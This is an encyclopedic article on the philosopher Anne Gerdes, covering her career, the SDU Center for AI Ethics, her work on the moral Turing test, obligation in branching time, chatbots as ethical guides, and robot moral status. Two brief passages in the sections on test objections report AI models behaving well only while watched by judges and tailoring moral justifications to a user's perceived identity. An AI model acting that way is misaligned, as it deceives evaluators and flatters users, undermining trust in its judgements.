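# Anne Gerdes: Career and Work on Robot Ethics and AI Ethics

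## Career, posts and research areas

Anne Gerdes is a professor of information science at the Kolding campus of the University of Southern Denmark (SDU) and leads the university's Center for AI Ethics. She writes on whether a machine could reason about right and wrong, whether people owe anything to robots, and who decides what counts as an ethical problem in artificial intelligence. Since about 2020 she has also worked on AI in health care. According to her SDU staff page, *Anne Gerdes*, she has more than 20 years of experience in research that combines philosophy, computer science and applied ethics.

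Her subjects include data ethics, AI ethics and robot ethics, which are overlapping but distinct fields. A municipality that keeps a list of elderly residents who have had a fall faces questions of data ethics even if it uses no artificial intelligence, such as who may see the list, how long to keep it and whether the residents agreed. If the municipality buys software that predicts who will fall next, it also faces questions of AI ethics, since the predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others and the staff may be unable to explain them. Questions of robot ethics, or roboethics, arise when a physical machine enters the residents' homes, lifts them, talks to them and perhaps wins their affection. Gerdes also works on what she calls AI Ethics by Design, which means trying to address such questions while engineers are still building the system.

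### From online trust to robots

Gerdes's research profile at the University of Southern Denmark does not list her degrees, including any doctorate, or the dates of her appointments, so the outline of her career has to come from her papers and projects.

Gerdes's early papers have little to do with robots. In *Virtual Learning Environments Revealing Preconditions for Trustful Collaboration and Reflection*, a conference abstract, she asked what students who work together online need in order to trust one another. She drew on the Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup, who thought of trust as self-surrender, in that anyone who speaks to another person puts something of themselves into that person's hands. If Løgstrup is right, trust is part of all human co-existence, so students do not have to create it from nothing, and the practical problem is to find what in the virtual classroom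 gets in its way. Gerdes published a journal article on the same theme in 2010.

She had meanwhile studied people whose jobs computers were changing. *The clash between standardisation and engagement* (2008; abstract on PhilPeople) draws on interviews with care workers and administrators in one Danish council's elderly care service, supported by a large quantitative study. It examines how they understood the introduction of IT and fixed standards in home care. The interviews covered only one council, and interviews with staff cannot establish how the change affected the elderly people themselves. The conflict in the title, between following a standard procedure and attending to a particular person, recurs often in her later writing on machines in care.

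The EU project HANDS (Helping Autism-diagnosed teenagers Navigate and Develop Socially) brought Gerdes closer to the study of persuasive technology, which is designed to change what people do without forcing them. Its researchers developed mobile tools of this kind to help young people with autism take a fuller part in society. In 2011 Gerdes published on the role of credibility in such tools. Teenagers have to trust the phone's advice enough to follow it, but they are easy to manipulate if they never doubt it.

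The same year, Gerdes wrote about cyborgs, people whose bodies or brains technology has altered. *The Tension Between Human and Cyborg Ethics* (2011) moves from medical treatment to enhancement, calls for regulation, and suggests that cyborgs may come to hold different values from *Homo sapiens*. Gerdes gave the reasoning in an earlier abstract, *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, which draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to argue that having a body matters for how people reach a common moral understanding. If so, beings with very different bodies may not share that understanding. The premise applies even more strongly to robots, which have never had human bodies.

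*Anne Gerdes*, an automatic bibliography, lists at least 24 of her papers from 2008 to 2025. The first title to mention robots is from 2014, for a paper on lethal autonomous robots in warfare. In 2015 she published an article on the moral Turing test, which judges a machine by the moral quality of its judgements or conduct and ignores its inner states, and another on moral consideration in robot ethics. By 2020 she was asking whether people need to understand social robots to grant them rights.

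After that, the titles become more combative. *AI can turn the clock back before we know it* appeared in 2021, and a 2022 paper called for a "Luddite turn" against "Neo-Tayloristic Vampire Robots". Taylorism, named after the American engineer Frederick Taylor, is a management method that breaks work into timed, standardised steps. The complaint resembles one she had heard in Danish home care fourteen years earlier about different technology.

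*A participatory data-centric approach to AI Ethics by Design* (2021) lists Gerdes in the Department of Design and Communication in Kolding. The programme for the opening of her center, in the University of Southern Denmark's *Launch event* (2023), lists her in the Department of Design, Media and Educational Science, where she still was in October 2025. Either the department changed its name or she changed departments between 2021 and 2023.

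### Research projects

The University of Southern Denmark lists Gerdes only as a participant in each of her projects. Any indication of what she did in them comes from the papers she published at the time.

ScandLE, a network on teaching problem-based learning in virtual environments, ran from November 2010 to November 2012 with support from NordForsk, the joint research funder of the Nordic countries. In problem-based learning, a group of students starts from an open problem and works out what it needs to know, with a teacher as guide. Online, the method depends heavily on trust between group members, which Gerdes had been writing about.

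EPOOLICE (2013–2015), short for "early Pursuit against Organized crime using envirOnmental scanning, the Law and IntelligenCE systems", was an EU project against organised crime. Environmental scanning means watching a wide range of sources for early signs of change, as companies do with their markets. It appeals to police because it could help them notice a new form of crime before anyone has reported it. This is ethically difficult because a system that looks for crime before there is a suspect has to look at information about people whom nobody suspects.

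Two of her papers from these years concern "an environmental scanning system for fighting organized crime", a description that matches EPOOLICE too closely to be a coincidence. The first, in 2013, discussed security and informational privacy. By 2014 she was presenting a design framework for preserving privacy in such a system. She had moved from describing a problem to proposing how engineers should address it, and much of her later work on design takes the same approach. Such a framework can limit what a system collects and who may see it, but it cannot by itself settle the political question of whether the police should have the system.

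In 2016 and 2017 she took part in a smaller project to draw up recommendations for a partly online, partly classroom-based course in data management for PhD students in the humanities and health sciences. This project and ScandLE are the clearest evidence of her work on teaching.

The Primacy of Tense: A. N. Prior Now and Then (September 2016 to September 2021) was on a quite different subject, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior (1914–1969), who invented tense logic in the 1950s. Logicians then usually treated a proposition as permanently true or false. Prior let its truth change with time and added operators for the tenses. P*p* means "it was the case that *p*", and F*p* means "it will be the case that *p*". Two more operators follow by negation. G*p*, "it will always be the case that *p*", is equivalent to ¬F¬*p*, which denies that *p* will ever be false. Similarly, H*p*, "it has always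 been the case that *p*", is equivalent to ¬P¬*p*.

The project's title refers to Prior's view that past, present and future are more basic than the ordering of events by date. In one of his arguments, someone leaves the dentist and exclaims "thank goodness that's over". They are glad that the appointment is past, not that it ended at three o'clock on a certain Friday, since that fact was available the day before and brought no relief then. A list of dated events does not include the fact that the appointment is past. Opponents reply that such a list leaves out nothing real, and that the relief reflects only the speaker's position in time. They can add that physics does not single out any moment as the present.

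Gerdes has used deontic tense logic, a formal logic that combines obligation with time and possibility, in thinking about moral machines. This logic is relevant to ethics because it can express how duties change over time. For example, a nurse who must give a drug by noon can still do so at eleven. At one o'clock the nurse can no longer meet that duty and has others, such as telling the doctor.

Her last large project before her current ones was MAS-AI (December 2020 to October 2023), which produced a model for assessing the value of AI in hospitals.

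### Collaborators and prizes

Her longest collaboration is with Peter Øhrstrøm of Aalborg University, a historian of the logic of time. They wrote the moral Turing test article together in 2015 and, in 2025, a paper on whether chatbots could serve as guides to virtue ethics, with euthanasia as the test case. With the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, she edited a collection on the moral and legal standing of social robots, published with their editorial in 2022. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, a 2014 conference volume had already included both a paper of hers and Coeckelbergh's paper on responsibility and self-driving cars.

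In 2023, Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen published a systematic review of value sensitive design, a family of methods for building the values of the people a technology affects into its design. They reviewed studies from 1996 to 2023 to see what had happened to the method's technical investigations, the part that deals with the technology itself. She and Bo Kampmann Walther co-wrote a paper arguing against the feasibility of AI consciousness and presented it in Lisbon at the 2025 meeting of ETHICOMP, a long-running conference series on the ethics of computing.

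Gerdes has won two paper prizes. The first was a best paper award at CACIC 2011, the Argentine Congress of Computer Science, in La Plata. The second came in April 2016, when the publisher Emerald named one of her articles a Highly Commended Paper in its Literati Network Awards. The University of Southern Denmark does not identify either winning paper. The Emerald winner was probably one of her two 2015 articles in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, an Emerald journal, because Emerald's awards normally go to articles from the previous year. One was the moral Turing test article, and the other was a study of robots and intelligent systems in science fiction films, including *I, Robot*.

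### The Center for AI Ethics

In *Center for AI Ethics*, Gerdes (2023) invited colleagues to the opening of the new center on 8 December 2023 at SDU's main campus in Odense. The center belongs to the Faculty of Humanities. Gerdes gave the afternoon's last talk, "AI Ethics – Why and How?", after others had spoken on synthetic data, AI as an "employee of the year", and breast cancer screening.

In the University of Southern Denmark's *Center for AI Ethics*, the center's founders acknowledge that AI can benefit society but are concerned about diversity, accountability, lack of transparency, privacy, and the risk that AI will amplify structural inequalities. They consider ethical AI a social, cultural and political matter as well as a technical one, so they conclude that computer scientists and engineers have to work with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. The center's three activities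 are research, public dialogue and education.

The steering committee follows the same principle. Peter Schneider-Kamp is a professor of computer science and also chief innovation officer at the Danish company Ordbogen. Dorthe Brogård Kristensen, a professor in consumption studies, works on digital health and self-tracking devices. Charlotte Vinblad Rasmussen has led IT in finance and energy, and Hanne Bjerre Cowling, who took her PhD at SDU, runs the data privacy and ethics compliance programme at the window maker VELUX. Three of the four have worked for companies that mostly buy or adapt AI, unlike the large developers whose influence on AI ethics Gerdes has criticised.

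Much of the center's activity consists of talks and meetings open to people outside the field. In January 2024, some 300 pupils from the business college IBC came to Kolding for a lecture on AI and surveillance. That June, the center and the Danish Life Science Cluster, an industry network, held a meeting titled "Who is responsible when the algorithm fails?", according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Nyheder og events*. Anine Henriksen, a junior researcher at the center, gave its 2025 Ada Lovelace Lecture on what people disclose to AI companions and the risks to their privacy and safety. In October 2025, Gerdes received 3.7 million kroner from Independent Research Fund Denmark for a project on responsible AI in Danish health care.

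### Moral agents and moral patients

Most of Gerdes's work on robots depends on the distinction between moral agents and moral patients, which moral philosophers drew long before robots existed. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being whose treatment by others can be right or wrong for its own sake. An ordinary adult is both an agent and a patient.

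Suppose a nursing home has a robot that lifts residents out of bed and brings them their medicine. A clear-minded resident refuses her heart tablets. The robot can drop the matter, press her, or call a nurse against her wishes. If it presses her until she gives in, someone may have acted wrongly, but it is unclear who. It could be the manufacturer that wrote or trained the software, the home that bought the robot, or the nurse on duty who left it to do its round alone. Anyone who also blames the robot is treating it as a moral agent.

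That afternoon a visitor kicks the robot over for fun. He owes the home for the damage and may owe the residents an apology for frightening them. Only someone who considers the robot a moral patient will think he also owes it something. The answer about the tablets doesn't settle this question, because a being can be wronged even if nobody blames it for what it does, as is the case with a newborn child.

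It is harder to be sure about the reverse case, an agent that is not a patient. One can imagine a robot that weighs reasons well and answers for its choices but has no welfare that anyone could damage. Some would object that holding a being responsible means blaming it, and that blame is empty if nothing matters to the one blamed. On that view, the robot must be a patient before it can be an agent. The disagreement is about what a being needs in order to be responsible.

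Moral consideration means taking a being into account when deciding how one ought to act towards it. People can protect a thing without considering it for its own sake. For example, a manager who bans kicking a robot because it upsets the residents is protecting the robot for the residents' sake.

An "artificial moral agent" is a machine built to follow or work out moral standards when it acts, and a machine may fit that description without being responsible for anything. Gerdes relied on this distinction in *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, an abstract for a 2016 conference. *Phronēsis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the grasp of a particular situation that lets a person see what to do in it. She allowed that engineers might eventually build a robot with an "as if" version, meaning enough situational awareness to behave as a wise person would. In the nursing home, such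 a robot would stop pressing the resident, or fetch the nurse, at the right time. But Gerdes denied that this would make it an ethical agent, on the ground that *phronēsis* is "presumably not computationally tractable". Much of her argument depends on that assumption, and someone who thinks practical wisdom is just a very refined skill at reading situations will want to know what the robot still lacks.

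## Can a machine reason morally?

A year before the *phronēsis* abstract, Gerdes had asked how a robot would have to behave, leaving aside what it might lack. In *Issues in robot ethics*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) discuss a test for a moral machine and then try to express in formal logic some of the reasoning the machine would need to pass it.

### The moral Turing test

A computer passes the original Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if an interrogator cannot tell its messages from a person's. In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues adapted the test to morality by having judges compare a machine's moral judgements or conduct with a person's.

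Allen's group objected that people lie, lose their temper and neglect one another, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person may be no better than one. The group therefore suggested a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judges assess which agent is more reliably moral across a range of situations. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take up this version because people will depend on robots for their safety. They want a robot to follow its rules without getting distracted the way a tired nurse might. Another reason to ask more of machines is that a software fault can affect every home that bought the robot, whereas a nurse's lapse harms one ward.

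However, the comparison needs a standard. Judges decide the result, so their own moral views affect it, unlike in chess, where the rules determine who won. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm start from the standards that human society normally accepts, which work well enough for theft but badly for euthanasia.

Following the American computer scientist Drew McDermott, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm distinguish ethical reasoning from ethical decision-making. Ethical reasoning means working out from moral principles what one ought to do. It can be very complex, but a programmer can hope to formalise it because it has the same structure as other reasoning. Ethical decision-making involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. A nurse may work out that she should stay with a frightened patient after her shift, but she makes an ethical decision only if she stays when she wants to go home and is free to leave. A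 robot has no such wish. To pass the test, it needs some way to represent free choice but need not be free itself, so even a clear pass would mean less than it seems.

The American philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use his scale to say how far they expect machines to get:

- Ethical impact agents simply affect people for better or worse. In Qatar, for example, robot jockeys have spared young boys the dangers of camel racing.
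- Implicit ethical agents have built-in safeguards, like a cash machine that blocks payments when the pattern suggests fraud.
- Explicit ethical agents carry out moral reasoning within a limited field, because their programming causes them to.
- Full ethical agents have consciousness, free will and intentions, as humans do, so others can hold them responsible.

Moor advised researchers to concentrate on limited explicit agents and regarded robots with mental states as speculation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take the same approach, so the machine they discuss is an artificial moral agent, not a moral agent in the full sense.

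Many philosophers would object that a test of behaviour misses what matters. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well. For Kant, an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, so when a shopkeeper gives correct change to protect his reputation, his act has none. The American philosopher John Searle made a related point about understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to reply to messages in Chinese. The replies make sense to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols by rule, could pass the Turing test without understanding anything.

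Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that inner states may count, but they reply that performance is all anyone has to go on when judging people or robots. They point out that people call a woman generous because she "acts out of generosity". This example rather supports the other side, since acting *out of* generosity means having a certain motive. Conduct is good evidence of motive in people because the observer is built much like the person observed, but it is weaker evidence in a machine that engineers have designed to pass the test. The reply therefore justifies using behaviour to decide whether a robot is safe to have around, which is mainly what an engineer needs to know, but it does not answer the objection about moral worth.

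### Obligation in branching time

To pass the test, a robot needs some method of moral reasoning. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take three options from Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. In a top-down design, programmers write a moral theory into the machine as rules. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples and correction, as a neural network does. A hybrid combines the two and adds virtue ethics, based on the idea that people become good through habit. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm called the hybrid "rather futuristic" and concentrated on rules, partly because people cite rules when they explain what they did.

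In 2004, Michael Anderson and colleagues designed a rule-based program that uses the seven duties listed by the British philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and self-improvement. For each duty that an action affects, the program multiplies intensity, duration and probability, then adds the results. The sum makes sense only if breaking a promise and relieving pain can be measured on the same scale, which Ross would have doubted.

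Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argue that the machine must also handle time and possibility, whatever theory the programmers choose. In their example, an agent in situation S0 must choose between two scenarios for tomorrow, S1 and S2. They leave the scenarios abstract, but the care robot from the nursing home can serve as an illustration. At S0, this evening, the resident has refused her heart tablets. In S1, the robot has pressed her and she has taken them by tomorrow, while in S2 it has let the matter drop and she has not.

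Time branches again after each scenario. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm call each possible course of events a chronicle. Two chronicles run through S1 (c10 and c11), and two run through S2 (c20 and c21). After S1, for instance, the resident might forgive the robot or stop letting it into her room.

They describe this tree in Prior's tense logic, with a number added to show how far ahead to look, so F(1) means "tomorrow it will be the case that". M means "it is possible that" and N means "it is necessary that". Each can be defined using the other, since N*p* is equivalent to ¬M¬*p* (*p* is necessary if its negation is impossible). Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be full descriptions of the two scenarios, and let *p* be "the resident has taken the tablets", which follows from *s*₁ and contradicts *s*₂.

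| Formula | Meaning | At S0 |
|---|---|---|
| MF(1)*s*₁ | *s*₁ may hold tomorrow | true |
| MF(1)*s*₂ | *s*₂ may hold tomorrow | true |
| NF(1)*p* | she must have taken the tablets by tomorrow, whatever happens | false |
| NF(1)¬*p* | she must not have taken them by tomorrow, whatever happens | false |
| F(1)*p* ∨ F(1)¬*p* | either she will have taken them or she will not | true |

A statement about tomorrow is necessary only if it comes true on every chronicle that passes through S0. She has taken the tablets on c10 and c11 but not on c20 and c21, so neither outcome is necessary. If *p* held on all four chronicles, there would be no choice to make. The robot can represent free choice in this way without having free choice itself.

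The last row depends on a choice between two theories of the future. Prior preferred the theory named after the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, in which "will" means "will, whatever happens". On that reading, both halves of the last formula are false this evening, and so is the whole formula. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm choose the theory named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, in which "will" refers to the course that events actually take. They consider it closer to everyday reasoning, since in ordinary speech a nurse who says "she'll take them" and turns out to be right has told the truth.

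They then add an operator O, for "it is obligatory that", and consider how it should connect with the others. According to what they call the Kantian principle, whatever is obligatory is possible:

OF(*x*)*p* → MF(*x*)*p*

If the robot ought to bring it about that the resident has her tablets within *x* days, then she has them by then on at least one chronicle. The Hintikka principle, named after the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, makes whatever is impossible forbidden:

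¬MF(*x*)*p* → O¬F(*x*)*p*

Replacing *p* with ¬*p* here gives, in the Ockham version, the strange result that whatever is inevitable is obligatory. For example, if a patient will die by morning no matter what anyone does, then it is obligatory that the patient die by morning. A logician can accept this by reading "obligatory" as "true in every acceptable future", because whatever holds in all futures holds in the acceptable ones, but a designer would not want such an obligation on a care robot's list of duties. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm leave open which principles to accept.

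To decide whether to press the resident, the robot needs facts and moral rules as well as the logic. Prior wrote in 1949 that "our true present obligation could be automatically inferred" from a complete description of the situation and all the relevant moral rules, if anyone could ever have both. Nobody can, because that would take a God's-eye view. A robot cannot list every chronicle, and its designers can never be sure they have included every rule that matters. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm link this to the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying in advance everything that may be relevant to an action.

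Prior also refused to define obligation as whatever has the best total consequences, because an act may not yet have a definite set of total consequences when the agent chooses it. In the tree, for example, either c10 or c11 may follow if the robot brings about S1, and which one does can depend on what the resident or the nurse freely chooses later. Utilitarians usually answer that an agent should go by expected consequences, weighted by probability, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm say that a working system will need some probabilistic reasoning.

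Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that programmers can build useful systems for a restricted domain, but that every such system will be incomplete and eventually need revision. In 2015 they thought reasonable candidates for the logic were "not too far away". The field has since taken a different route from the one they expected. Most of the moral advice people now get from machines comes from language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and whose developers don't program in an operator for obligation. The logic may still be useful for checking such a model's reasoning.

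### The detective and the girl

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use the 2004 film *I, Robot* to ask whether people should welcome a robot that passes the comparative test. The film is set in 2035, when polite robot servants obey the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. After a car accident, Detective Spooner is in a river, trying to save a 12-year-old girl from drowning. A robot calculates that Spooner has the better chance of survival and saves him, and the girl dies. He has disliked robots ever since and is sure that a human would have saved her.

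Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give no probabilities. For illustration, if Spooner had a 50% chance of survival with the robot's help and the girl had 10%, a robot that maximises the expected number of survivors would go to Spooner. It could also defend the choice on non-utilitarian grounds. The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect where it would forbid the same harm as a means to a good end. The girl's death would be a side effect, since the robot does not use it to save Spooner.

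On their reading, the robot misses the ethical demand described by K. E. Løgstrup, whose account of trust Gerdes had used in her early work. Løgstrup argued that because people are always in one another's hands, each faces a demand to act entirely for the other's sake. The demand is paradoxical, because anyone who notices it as a demand can only obey it, and obedience falls short of acting purely for the other. Løgstrup accepted that people weigh arguments for and against, but he thought ethics should also remind them of the concerns they set aside when they act, however good their arguments were. The robot calculates the best solution and sets the girl aside without any such reminder.

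This is persuasive as a criticism of the robot's attitude but less so as a criticism of its choice. Spooner's life was in the robot's hands as much as the girl's was, so Løgstrup's demand comes from both of them and does not determine whom it should save. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also state as fact Spooner's belief that a human would have saved the girl, and their only evidence is a film. Emergency doctors who cannot treat everyone take chances of survival into account, and few people think them inhuman for it.

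From this case they argue that any formal system of ethics will have unacceptable consequences in some situation, so human ethics "will, in principle, transcend any formal system". Each revision of the system is open to another counterexample. A programmer might answer Spooner, for instance, by giving a child's life extra weight. With the illustrative figures, any weight above five times an adult's would send the robot to the girl. But if her chance were 1%, the weight would have to exceed fifty, and if her chance were low enough, even Spooner would presumably want the robot to save the adult.

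In their closing remarks, however, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm admit that humans "are faced with the very same fact". People also find that their principles lead to unacceptable results, and revise them. That weakens the larger conclusion a good deal. The argument is good evidence that a fixed set of rules will fail somewhere, but people do not follow a fixed set of rules either, and a machine that could revise its own would share their advantage. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm could reply that someone must first see that a result is unacceptable, and that no formal system contains this ability. That reply repeats the assumption about *phronēsis*, which the river case does not prove. They also suggest a way around the problem, a system that learns from experience by relying on people it trusts, though they say the main difficulty would be working out whom it should trust.

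### Objections to the test

*Ethical Issues Concerning Lethal Autonomous Robots in Warfare* (Gerdes, 2014) proposed a "Moral Military Turing Test" as a starting point for discussing how to program such weapons. Gerdes found a hybrid of rules and learning promising, though she doubted that a computer could have practical wisdom (*phronēsis*). She accepted that soldiers bond with machines and may sometimes have good reasons to prefer them to people, and that in some civilian settings it makes sense to spread moral responsibility across humans and machines. She rejected spreading responsibility this way in war, even if a machine could pass the test, because respect for the victims' dignity requires that particular human beings answer for the deaths.

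Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that the idea of the test was a mistake, and they cited Gerdes and Øhrstrøm among those who had continued to pursue it. They wrote that a test based on imitation rewards deception, lets poor reasoning through, and may hold a machine to a lower moral standard than it could reach. They preferred verification, in which engineers design the system's reasoning to be transparent and accountable so that others can tell beforehand how it will act. A machine can pass the comparative test without imitating anyone, which answers part of this criticism, but it could still deceive the judges by behaving well only while they are watching. The logical half of Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's paper is close to what Arnold and Scheutz wanted, because an inspector can read an explicit rule about obligation and check what follows from it before the robot enters anyone's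 home.

Verification is much harder with language models because their reasoning does not consist of readable rules. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can recover some moral categories from a model's internal activity, but it also reviews signs that the morality is brittle. Earlier studies found gaps between the principles that models stated and their judgements of concrete cases, and found that models adapted their moral justifications to the user's perceived identity. A judge who sees one good answer at a time would not notice either of these faults.

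*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* adds that the usual versions of the test measure how well a machine talks about morality, although morality is mainly about what one does. This objection applies less to Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who wanted to judge actions, than to the tests researchers have since run on chatbots.

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn, of the University of Agder in Norway, also defends the test. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) treats a pass as enough to show that an AI can act morally, but a failure as inconclusive. This is a stronger claim than Gerdes and Øhrstrøm made, since they considered a pass only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. Diane Proudfoot criticised Bohn's paper the same year, and he answered her in 2025.

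### Tests on language models

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the test in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The participants, who did not at first know that any came from a machine, rated GPT-4's moral reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Yet they could recognise the machine's answers when asked to, which *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) attributes to the answers' lower emotional engagement. GPT-4 thus did well on the comparative test but failed the original one, a combination that Allen's group had allowed for 24 years earlier. However, the ratings measure how good the reasoning seemed to readers, which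 favours fluent writing.

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, readers judged a model's moral advice to be at least as good as a professional ethicist's, which may be a more significant achievement than outperforming ordinary people. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that language models reason about morality "way better" than the average human. He does not think their lack of emotion and self-consciousness has kept them from giving reasonable answers.

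*Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports a more mixed result from two experiments. The researchers scored models and people on five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. On the standard short cases from earlier studies, where the relevant features are already plain, the models generally beat people without expert training. But when the researchers wrote new cases that buried those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. This looks like the frame problem that worried Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, although the result doesn't show that all models have it. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the weakness may not have lasted.

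### Kierkegaard's preaching machine

Ten years after their first article, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm returned to the subject, this time with chatbots that people were already using. *Exploring LLM chatbots as potential guides to virtue ethics* (2025) begins with the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855), who valued Aristotle's attention to character and practical wisdom and despised the clergy of his day as hypocrites. He imagined replacing these priests with machines that would deliver sermons and ethical guidance. According to *Machinery, Monstrosity, and Bestiality* (2014), a scathing review of his book *Practice in Christianity* provoked the idea.

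Something like his machine now exists. In the summer of 2023, about 300 people in Bavaria attended a church service that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had created with ChatGPT, with computer-generated preachers on a screen. One attendee said afterwards that there was "no heart and no soul" in it, The Conversation reported. Zheng et al. (2026) write in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that millions of people have used chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even gods, some of them to confess.

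Kierkegaard's joke has a serious point. A machine cannot be a hypocrite, as a bad priest can, because it has no life of its own that could contradict what it preaches. For the same reason, it cannot live by what it preaches, and virtue ethics is about how people live and what they become by acting well or badly over the years.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that chatbots can support ethical reflection but that human consciousness remains necessary for ethical decisions. Their test case is assisted dying and euthanasia. For example, a man with a terminal illness might ask for help to die, and his daughter might not know whether to support him. A chatbot can explain the law to her and set out the arguments about autonomy and pressure on vulnerable people. It can also ask whether her father is in pain that a doctor could treat, or afraid of being a burden. But unlike her, it will not lose a father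 or have to live with having encouraged or opposed him.

The conclusion follows the distinction the two made in 2015 between reasoning about ethics and deciding. Hagendorff could accept most of it, since his claim is about the quality of the reasoning. The conclusion also doesn't depend on Gerdes's separate argument that AI consciousness is not feasible, because even a conscious chatbot would not be the man's daughter. It is weaker as a case against taking guidance from machines. People have long taken moral guidance from books, which are not conscious either, and the daughter brings her own consciousness to whatever she reads. Unlike a book, a chatbot answers her, and it may change its moral reasons to fit what it infers about her. If it does, she may mistake her own first inclination for independent advice.

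## Should robots receive moral consideration?

In a 2015 article on how people ought to treat robots, Gerdes argues against the relational turn, the view that a being's moral status comes from the relations people form with it rather than from its own properties. Mark Coeckelbergh set out this view in 2010, and David Gunkel defends a more radical form of it.

### The relational argument

Philosophers usually decide whether a being is a moral patient by checking whether it has some property. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer asks whether it is sentient, meaning able to suffer or enjoy things. The American philosopher Tom Regan asked whether an animal is the "subject of a life", with wants, memories and expectations of its own. Coeckelbergh's argument against this approach runs roughly as follows:

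1. Rights theories, utilitarianism and, in the end, virtue ethics all base moral status on properties such as reason, sentience or human nature.
2. People cannot agree which property matters, and they cannot prove that a particular being has it.
3. What people do know is how a being appears to them, which depends on the situation and on the society they live in.
4. Moral consideration should therefore rest on how a being appears within a relation, and it can come in degrees.
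5. Some robots already appear to people as more than instruments, so people may owe them some consideration, though less than full rights.

He adds that any demanding test excludes some humans, such as newborns, who cannot reason, and sleeping adults, who may not be conscious. The usual tests also give little guidance on the robots people will live with in the near future, which are neither conscious nor sentient but which people still grow fond of.

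If Coeckelbergh is right, there is no single answer for all robots. A companion robot and a factory robot could deserve different treatment even if they ran the same software. He applies the same method to animals. He would examine how the meat industry relates to pigs, and why people relate so differently to their pets, before asking what kind of animal a pig is.

Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another's face makes a demand on us, before we know what the other is. In 2018, Gunkel distinguished whether robots *can* have rights from whether they *should*, and criticised the habit of settling the first question before asking the second. In *The Rights of Machines*, he turns to health care and complains that most writers on care robots ask how to control the machines for the sake of human rights, while few ask how people should respond to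 machines that look after them.

The weakest step in the relational argument is from how people know about a being to what gives it moral status. A doctor learns of a patient's pain only from how the patient looks and what he says, but the reason to give him morphine is the pain. If he is faking, there is no such reason, even if the doctor never finds out. A relationalist can reply that nobody can check for pain except through appearances. This reply is more plausible for robots than for people and dogs, for the same reason that conduct is weaker evidence of motive in a machine.

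### From "as if" to "if"

Gerdes accepts that people treat even simple robots as if they had minds. She cites, among other studies, a 2007 experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people to play a game with the iCat, a talking robot with a cat's face, and then switch it off. The researchers varied whether the robot played intelligently and whether it had an agreeable manner, and each participant met only one of the four versions. The robot begged to stay on, and the researchers timed how long people hesitated.

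People hesitated about three times as long with the intelligent, agreeable robot as with the one that was neither. This shows that behaviour alone can change how people treat a machine, but not that they believed the robot had a mind, since they may have been amused, embarrassed or unsure whether the experimenter was serious. Gerdes's argument requires only that people respond *as if* the robot had a mind, while Coeckelbergh's also requires that such responses can be a reason to treat it better.

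Gerdes objects that the relational turn risks changing this "as if" into "if", obscuring what matters between humans. She cites the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who held that people often rely on fictions they know to be false because the fictions are useful. A nursing home resident who says goodnight to a robot may be relying on such a fiction. But if her family visits less and the home cuts its evening staff because she has the robot for company, they are counting the robot as a person, and she becomes lonelier.

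This worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and Gerdes's argument includes no measure of how often it comes true. The robot might equally give the family something to talk about when they visit. Coeckelbergh could also reply that the objection assumes people know there is no mind behind the "as if", which he denies.

Gerdes proposes replacing the relational turn with a human-centred framework based on Kant's theory of virtue (*Tugendlehre*) and his Formula of Humanity. She points out that this framework is relational too. Her abstract doesn't include the steps of the argument, so the reasoning in the next two paragraphs is Kant's, applied to robots.

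Under the Formula of Humanity, people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the capacity to set purposes and act on reasons. A patient may use a nurse's help if he respects that she has her own purposes. People cannot wrong a robot by using it merely as a means if its only purposes are the ones its makers gave it.

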